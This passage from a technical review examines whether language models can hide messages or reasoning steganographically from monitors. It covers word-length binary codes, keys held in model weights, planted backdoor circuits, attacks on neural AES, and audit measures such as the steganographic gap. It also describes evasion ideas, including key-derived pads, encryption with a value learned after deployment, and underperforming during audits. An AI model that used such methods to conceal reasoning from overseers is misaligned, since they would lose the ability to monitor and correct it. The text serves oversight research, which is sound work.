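The models therefore selected an operation they already knew, and the researchers supplied the key. When Ding and colleagues asked for hidden messages instead of encrypted numbers, a model proposed the methods and was scored on the quality of the visible answer, minus a penalty for suspicion. Their printed example signals one bit by including or omitting the comma before "and" in lists, and it uses no key. Senders got a single bit through 91% of the time, but the success rate fell as messages grew longer. Methods based on word frequencies did worse, apparently because the models miscalculated the frequencies.

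### Patterns that the instructions did not specify

Newer models sometimes choose more elaborate codes without being trained to. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 texts in which one of three models tried to hide a short phrase in its answer to an ordinary request. The prompt included one of six encoding rules, such as 8-bit binary or a fixed letter substitution. It also required that a monitor not notice the message, so a visible string of 0s and 1s was a poor choice.

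In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to hide the phrase "serene lakes" in binary and wrote 96 words about a sports league. Words with an even number of letters stood for 0, and words with an odd number stood for 1. The first eight words are "That old union was soon made the first". Their lengths are 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5, which gives 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter s.

Tailor and colleagues found six patterns of this kind that the rules had not specified.

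| Pattern that carries the message | Texts |
|---|---|
| Odd or even word lengths | 158 |
| First letters from A–M or N–Z | 163 |
| First letters as hexadecimal digits | 146 |
| Word lengths as hexadecimal digits | 38 |
| First letters as Base64 symbols | 14 |
| First letters after the letter substitution | 187 |
| Total | 706 |

Gemini wrote 675 of these texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 23 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight. A fixed program can recover the message from each one. When the researchers paired 1,500 texts with the wrong messages, the program found no matches, so the original matches are not coincidences. But the researchers worked out the patterns after looking at the texts, so they may have missed others. A match also does not prove that the model chose the pattern deliberately.

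This is good evidence that a pretrained model can supply a way of hiding a message that nobody described to it. It also shows that such a code can leave a noticeable pattern in the text. None of the 96 words about the sports league has fewer than three letters, so the passage never uses "a", "of", "to" or "in". An analyst who counted word lengths would notice this without knowing there was a message.

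The codes can seem readable only by the model that wrote them because other models count poorly. Gemini decoded 157 of the 158 texts based on odd and even word lengths, while GPT-5.4-mini decoded 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. GPT and Claude mainly had trouble extracting the bits, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. When given the correct bits for 12 of these texts, GPT recovered all 12 messages and Claude recovered 11.

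Across the whole experiment, the models also recovered 946 messages from texts in which the program found nothing. Some of these texts may contain codes the researchers did not think of. In others, the decoder may have completed a phrase that was only partly there. Gemini seems to do this, because when the researchers altered one letter of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, it returned the original phrase 44 times.

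### The key in the prompt and the key in the weights

A model needs a key to keep a message secret from someone who knows the method, and knowledge of cryptography does not provide one. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) describes a way to hide a message in a model's responses so that no efficient observer can tell them from ordinary ones, but the scheme assumes a secret key that the observer lacks.

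The key could be in the prompt. In *CARTS* (2026), a designed hiding scheme, the private key is a secret prompt. This can work against an outsider who sees only the messages, but a developer's monitor usually has access to the prompt too, so it has the key.

The remaining place a key could come from is the model's weights. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) outlines a simple way to do this. The sender asks a model for 70 pseudorandom characters, using settings that make the output repeatable, and adds them to the characters of the message. The receiver makes the same request and subtracts the pseudorandom characters to recover the message. The demonstration used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which anyone could query, but using a privately fine-tuned model would exclude people without access to it.

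The same request produces the same 70 characters, so every message after the first reuses the pad. The sender could get a new pad each time by including a new number in the request. The model then computes a keyed function, with its weights as the key and the number as the input, and the pads are secure only if that function is pseudorandom. Ordinary training does nothing to make a model's "random" characters meet that standard.

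Finding a fresh input is easier than finding the function. A model that samples its words at random produces new randomness in every answer, so it could use its own opening sentence as the input, as long as that sentence is long and varied enough not to repeat.

Even a perfect function in the weights would not keep messages secret from the developer, who can run a second copy of the model as the receiver. In Tailor and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini was the best decoder of its own texts. The copy might decode hidden reasoning internally and use it without writing it out. The developer would then have to look for the content in the copy's activations, which is harder than reading text but does not require breaking a cipher.

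Public-key encryption is an exception. If the weights contain only a public key, the developer can encrypt as the model does but cannot decrypt. The table assumes that the cipher itself is secure.

| Where the secret is | Outsider who sees only the messages | Monitor that also reads prompts | Developer with prompts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Cannot decode | Can decode | Can decode |
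| In the weights | Cannot decode | Can decode only by running the model | Can decode |
| Outside the model, which holds a public key | Cannot decode | Cannot decode | Cannot decode |

In the last row, the model cannot decode its own messages either. This would suit an attacker who plants a public key in a model and collects its output, as with TrojanStego, but it is useless for a model that hides its reasoning from a monitor and needs to read that reasoning a few lines later.

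### Where the model would do the computation

A model with a key in its weights still has to compute the keyed function, either in the text it writes or inside a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each token. If the model writes out each round of a cipher, a monitor that reads them can usually work backwards to the key. The model could hide these steps in innocent text only if it already had a secure way to hide things. Running the cipher with a tool also exposes the key to any monitor that sees the program and its inputs. Tools do have advantages, since a program can run AES without arithmetic mistakes, and Tailor and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Rippin and others that finds that tool access can help models implement sophisticated hiding schemes.

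That leaves the forward pass, where current models seem to have little spare capacity. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could work out an intermediate result and hide it in an answer to an unrelated question within one pass. Current frontier models could not sustain this. Every model did better on every family of tasks when it wrote meaningless filler than when it tried to hide its reasoning.

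Schulz and colleagues found much the same when they prompted eight leading models without training them. The models had to track a ball under five moving cups while answering a user's question, and to record the ball's position in the answer's formatting. They usually recorded the first few positions correctly, but then their accuracy fell to chance. The hidden record never made the final answer more accurate than answering immediately.

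One model, GPT-5.5, did better on the knapsack task. It kept track of a bit through 24 steps and gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. At each step it only had to update and record one bit. In a keyed version, it would also have to produce a new pseudorandom bit in the same pass. Otherwise, a monitor that knew the rule could read the record.

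These are limits of present models under prompting. Theory does not show that they are permanent, since a transformer is deep enough to contain a pseudorandom function. Li and Zeng prove that a single transformer layer can approximate AND, OR or XOR on the binary digits of two numbers, but someone would still have to find the weights.

### Cryptographic circuits built by hand

Cryptographers have constructed such weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company adds a circuit that checks digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, carry a valid signature,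 the circuit reverses the network's decision.

The network contains only the public key. Someone who can only query the network and lacks the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. This is a backdoor and not a code for messages, but it shows that a network can contain working cryptography while the secret key is kept outside it.

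Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that backdoors of this kind can survive further gradient descent. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so changing the circuit would not reduce the training loss. By the same reasoning, building the circuit would not reduce the loss either, although the paper does not make this point.

A stronger result holds even if the bank can inspect every weight. The company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering. The proof applies only to two simple types of model built on random features, not to language models. It shows that a secret can enter a network through its starting randomness even when the objective and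 the data are left unaltered.

### A correct cipher that leaks between 0 and 1

A network can compute a cipher perfectly and still be insecure, because it also accepts inputs that aren't bits. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues built AES from ReLU units and broke it by feeding it numbers other than 0 and 1 (*Deep Neural Cryptography*, 2026).

The building block is a unit that outputs 1 for one string of bits and 0 for every other, as Shamir explains in slides also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*. For 101, it is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). Adding up such units gives any function of a few bits, and AES is made of such functions. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, mixes the bytes with XORs, and XORs in part of the key.

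From this we can estimate the size of the whole cipher. AES-128 uses 160 S-boxes, each of which takes at most 255 units. Adding two units for each XOR brings the total to around 55,000 units in about 40 layers, not counting units that only pass values along. A language model with eight billion weights has several hundred thousand comparable units, which is enough. It has only about 30 layers, so depth is a tighter constraint, but units that XOR several bits at once would make the circuit shallower.

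The weakness lies in the first step, where the network XORs an input bit x with a key bit k by computing

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|.

For bits this is exactly XOR. Suppose that the attacker enters a tiny positive number ε instead of 0, and then −ε.

| Key bit | Result for ε | Result for −ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | ε |
| 1 | 1 − ε | 1 + ε |

If the key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives the same value both times, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If it is 1, the values differ, and the difference normally reaches the ciphertext. Two queries for each of the 128 positions reveal the whole key. Limiting inputs to between 0 and 1 stops this attack, but Shamir describes another that exploits the S-box and tries at most 256 values for each of the 16 key bytes.

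Gerault and colleagues recovered the key in every test against full AES-128. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports the same result for all three standard key lengths, over 1,000 random keys. A longer key does not protect against the attack, because the attack reads the key bit by bit instead of searching through possible keys.

Gerault and colleagues repair this problem by adding a few layers that push inputs near 0 or 1 to the exact value and force the output to zero for inputs in between. They prove that real-valued inputs then reveal nothing more than ordinary bits would. But the proof assumes exact real numbers, and computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) found an input that the protective layers fail to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 in 128 queries.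 Such an input exists in all four number formats they tested, so greater precision does not remove the problem. Limiting the inputs before the rounding step blocks this attack, but it is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure in ordinary computer arithmetic.

These attacks assume that the attacker can enter arbitrary numbers but cannot see the weights. They would add little against a code hidden in a language model, because a user can enter only tokens and a developer can already see the weights. They matter more as a warning about trained ciphers. Training on bits would not constrain how a cipher handles values between 0 and 1, and even the careful expert design attacked here had a flaw in how it handled such values.

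As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to show that training has produced a keyed cipher inside a network. The generators that Tao and Barkeshli's transformers learned to predict are not ciphers, and the codes in Schulz and colleagues' experiments had no key. One could test the selection argument directly by rewarding a pretrained model for passing messages that Eve cannot read when she has the prompt but not the weights.

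## How to tell whether a learned code is secure

If a model learned to send messages that no eavesdropper in the experiment could read, the experimenters would still have to find out whether the code was secure or the eavesdroppers were too weak to break it. Most available tests can only reveal weaknesses in the code.

| Test | What the tester needs | If the test succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
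| Training new eavesdropping networks | Signals and their messages | Eve can read at least part of the message | These networks could not, with this much data |
| Statistical randomness tests | Signals | The signal has a pattern, which may be harmless | The signal lacks the patterns tested for |
| Cryptanalysis of the extracted algorithm | An exact description of the code | The code has a known flaw | Nobody has found a flaw yet |
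| Classifiers on text | Texts with and without messages | Eve can tell that a message is there | This classifier could not |
| Classifiers on logits or activations | Access to the running model | The developer can detect the code | This classifier could not |
| Proof by reduction | An exact description and a hardness assumption | No efficient attacker can win the game in the definition, if the assumption holds | The code may or may not be secure |

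### Failed attacks and random-looking output

If one attack on a code fails, others may still succeed, and even the failed attack may have had an advantage too small to detect. If Eve guesses a million bits, her score typically varies by about 0.05 percentage points by chance, so the test could easily miss an advantage below 0.1 points. Measuring an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 2⁸⁰ guesses.

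New eavesdroppers are still worth training, since Abadi and Andersen's retrained Eves did better than the original ones. Xiao and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of network and measuring a cipher's strength by the best result. They add that this can never prove a cipher absolutely strong, because a better attack may appear later. Reported successes also need checking. An earlier researcher claimed that a network had learned to decrypt full DES from about 2,000 examples, but Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce the result.

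An insecure cipher can produce ciphertext that passes a randomness test, because these tests only look for simple patterns in a string of bits. The US standards institute NIST publishes a widely used set of 15, the simplest of which counts the 1s. Suppose Alice encrypts every message by XORing it with the binary digits of π. If the message is 100 zeros, the ciphertext is the first 100 of those digits, which contain 42 ones. Random strings of that length have 50 ones on average, and about 11% of them are at least as far from 50 as this one. The test normally rejects a string only if this figure is below 1%, so the ciphertext passes. But the cipher has no key, so anyone who knows the method can read every message.

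A cipher can pass statistical tests and still be insecure. Stanek (2018), in *Insufficient properties of image encryption algorithms*, designed a "Deliberately Weak Cipher" that has good statistical properties but is completely vulnerable. Saarinen (2022) reports in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that the weakest pseudorandom generators easily pass NIST's statistical tests. NIST (2010) warns that such testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Riesinger and Fuß (2025) also found imprecise constants in the tests' specification and bugs in the official program, which NIST is now revising.

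A secure cipher can also fail these tests. If Alice sends every bit of a secure ciphertext twice, the output has an obvious pattern, but Eve learns nothing new about the message. English text with a hidden message should fail as well, because ordinary English is not random.

### Why a proof needs the exact function

Cryptanalysis starts from a description of what the network computes. Coutinho and colleagues could get one because CryptoNet's rounded weights amount to a short list of XORs. For a very small code, a tester can instead check every case. 8-bit messages and 8-bit keys give only 65,536 combinations, and a computer can list the ciphertext for each. The list proves that the code is perfectly secret if each ciphertext is equally likely under every message.

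With 128-bit keys no such list is possible, and checking a sample is not enough. A network could compute AES correctly for every message except one, for which it outputs the key. A tester who tries a billion random messages has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of finding the exception. But Eve is allowed to study the network, which could reveal the exception, and in the chosen-plaintext game she can ask for that message to be encrypted and get the key.

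Such an exception would also break the reduction for the standard cipher. In that reduction, a tester without the key has to imitate Alice by taking the values of F_s from a sealed box, which it cannot do if the network also uses the key in some other way, however rarely. The description must also cover rounding, since Kim and Lee's attack on the protected AES network exploited a difference between real numbers and computer arithmetic.

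Even with an exact description of the learned function, a security proof would have to assume that this new function is pseudorandom, unless it turned out to be a known one such as AES. Only cryptanalysis could support that assumption. AES has had decades of it, but few cryptographers would spend years attacking a function that exists in one network.

### Detecting a code without reading it

Classifiers test whether Eve can detect a message, which she may be able to do even if she cannot read it. Their results also depend heavily on their input. For MEC-LLM, the AUC was 0.62 on text and 1.00 on logits.

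Measuring how much a model has changed is not a reliable test of whether its code is secure. Besides their limit on divergence, Westphal and colleagues prove one for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. It applies to a changed model that always outputs its most likely token, and limits how well that model can predict the original model's choices. Hiding one bit per token requires a perplexity of at least 1.41, but hiding more bits never raises this minimum above 2. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause changes of that size.

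Probing a model's activations can reveal a message even when the cipher is secure against outsiders, because the sender's activations must contain the message before it is encrypted. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the output hides a message, but not that the cipher is weak. An unsuccessful probe may just be too simple to detect the message.

### Comparing what a text is worth to two readers

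Most tests on text need innocent examples for comparison, but nobody has a sample of a model's reasoning that is known to contain no hidden content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, avoid this problem by measuring how much a text helps two readers. The first, the Receiver, may know the code. When testing for hidden reasoning, the Receiver is the model that wrote the text. The second, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. An auditor asks both readers the same question with and without the text.

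Let X be the question, Y the correct answer, Z the text, and U the best average score that a reader of a given kind can achieve. The value of the text to the Receiver is

I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X),

and I_sen is the same difference for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap and its normalised version are

Δ = I_rec − I_sen and Δ̃ = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 98% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 62%. The gains are 48 and 12 points, so the gap is 36 points. Dividing by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning the Sentinel's gain is three quarters smaller than the Receiver's. We subtract accuracy without the text because a more capable reader might answer more questions correctly anyway.

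Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on codes that they had supplied.

| Code | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rot13, which moves every letter 13 places in the alphabet | The Receiver's own model, shown only the encoded text | 1.00 |
| Coin problem, four codewords | Model trained without codewords | 0.92 |
| Coin problem, four codewords | Model trained on two of them | 0.29 |
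| Coin problem, two codewords | Model trained without codewords | 0.70 |
| Fixed replacement of letter pairs | GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| Fixed replacement of letter pairs | GPT-4.1 | 0.20 |
| Loan summaries whose tone signals the decision | The model before training | −1.00 |

A large gap is not evidence of security, as Rot13 shows. Anyone who recognises Rot13 can decode it in seconds, but the Sentinel had to answer immediately, using at most ten tokens. In the coin problem, giving Sentinels more tokens to reason with reduced the gap, and they worked out the meaning of the codewords more often.

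The coin experiment used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and the task from Skaf and colleagues. The prompt supplied the codes. In one run, "Sun" stood for heads and "Moon" for tails. In another, the model could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The reward had up to five terms.

| Term | Points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format | Solve the problem |
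| Monitor penalty | Grows with each use of "heads" or "tails", up to 1 | Avoid the plain words |
| Length penalty | −2 for a response of ten tokens or fewer | Keep the reasoning |
| Codeword bonus | 0.5 for each different codeword, up to four | Use all four codewords |
| Excess-codeword penalty | −0.2 for each codeword after the twelfth | Prevent lists of codewords without reasoning |

The first three terms were enough to teach the model "Sun" and "Moon", but with the larger code it kept using just one word for each side. Anwar and colleagues added the bonus to make it use both words. The model then sometimes wrote only codewords and stopped solving the problem, so they added the last penalty. That penalty's limit of twelve left some room, since no problem had more than eight flips.

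Having several words for one meaning makes a substitution code somewhat harder to break, but the monitor penalty gave the model no reason to use them. The researchers had to reward the extra words directly, and moving from two codewords to four earned one point, the same as a correct answer. In this run, the model was therefore fitting a supplied code.

The measured values are also slightly off. The text raised the four-codeword model's measured accuracy by 52 points, but the true gain cannot exceed 50, because with only two possible answers the best constant guess is right at least half the time. The accuracy measured by prompting the model without the text must therefore be lower than the model could achieve.

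The letter-pair results show a larger error of the same kind. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in the cipher while it wrote programs with a hidden backdoor, and the auditor asked which input triggered the backdoor. After 6,000 training examples, the gap was 1.00 with GPT-5 as the Sentinel, but GPT-5 often returned an empty answer. The researchers suspect its safety training made it refuse. GPT-4.1 could extract most of the secrets, so the cipher was weak.

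In the loan experiment, the model did not discover on its own that it could describe Welsh applicants positively and English ones negatively, so the researchers first rewarded it for doing so. It then learned to predict decisions that depended on nationality, without naming the nationality. Its summaries helped an untrained copy more than they helped the model itself, so the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar model for much longer, and it moved from a public code of this kind to one that its base model could not fully read. This is evidence that long training can make a code more private, but readers other than the base model might still be able to decode it.

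The measure did better than paraphrasing in a direct comparison. Anthropic has looked for hidden reasoning by paraphrasing a model's text, training one copy of the base model on the original and another on the paraphrase, and comparing the two. Anwar and colleagues planted six codes in loan summaries to test whether paraphrasing removes them. A mild paraphraser left five of the six at least 84% readable. A more aggressive one disrupted four but damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. Neither removed the two codes that depended on meaning, for example one that described the same job as either a strength or a weakness.

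All six codes produced gaps, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly an artefact, because the Sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of those summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote them in its own style first.

The auditor still has to ask the right question. Suppose the answer is a bit Y and the model encrypts Y ⊕ W, where W is a random bit that it will learn only after deployment. During the audit, even the Receiver gets nothing useful from the text, so the gap is zero. Once W is known, the Receiver can recover Y but the Sentinel cannot. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of questions, some encrypted message has zero gap on all of them. A model could also hide a gap by deliberately doing badly in the audit.

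### Whether the record is missing secure codes

Researchers mostly describe the codes they could read. If training sometimes produced a secure code, its output might look like noise or like ordinary writing, and researchers might discard the run as a failure or never notice the code. This could partly explain the lack of secure codes in published experiments.

In a controlled task, however, an experimenter can know that a code works without being able to read it. Abadi and Andersen chose random messages, and Bob could learn about them only from Alice's signal. If he gets every bit right, the signal must carry the message. If the code were also secure, a series of attackers would do no better than chance. Researchers would have good reason to publish that result, so selection is a poor explanation for the lack of secure codes in experiments of this kind.

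A correct answer is weaker evidence of a secure code when the text is a model's own reasoning. The answer to a coin problem, for example, follows from the question, so the model doesn't strictly need to write out its reasoning. If it answers correctly and no reader can find the steps in what it wrote, it may be using a secure code, or it may have done the calculation internally.

Testing the trained model without its text, as Anwar and colleagues do, separates some of these cases. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the text. If accuracy falls, the text may have carried hidden content, or it may just have given the model more forward passes in which to calculate. Replacing the text with filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Changing the text is also informative, as when Skaf and colleagues supplied the first letter of the model's code.

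If nobody can read the code, the experimenter could give the model reasoning it wrote for another coin problem with the opposite answer. A model that relies on a fixed code would then usually give the wrong answer, while one that calculates internally would still be right. Accuracy near 50% could mean either that the unfamiliar text confused the model or that the code is secure. If the model used the question as the fresh input to its cipher, reasoning from another question would decode to noise. This check identifies weak codes more reliably than strong ones, so part of the selection problem remains.

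Most of the experiments that failed to find a readable code also found no unexplained success. Two of Skaf and colleagues' three coin runs did not converge in the time allowed, so they produced no high score to explain. The main exception is Tailor and colleagues' experiment, in which models recovered 946 messages that the researchers' program did not.

Outside the laboratory, nobody usually knows what information a model's reasoning has to contain. With a coin problem, an experimenter can list the state after every flip and look for it in the text. Nobody has such a list for an agent that spends hours on a large program, so an auditor often cannot tell whether a necessary step is missing from its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding.
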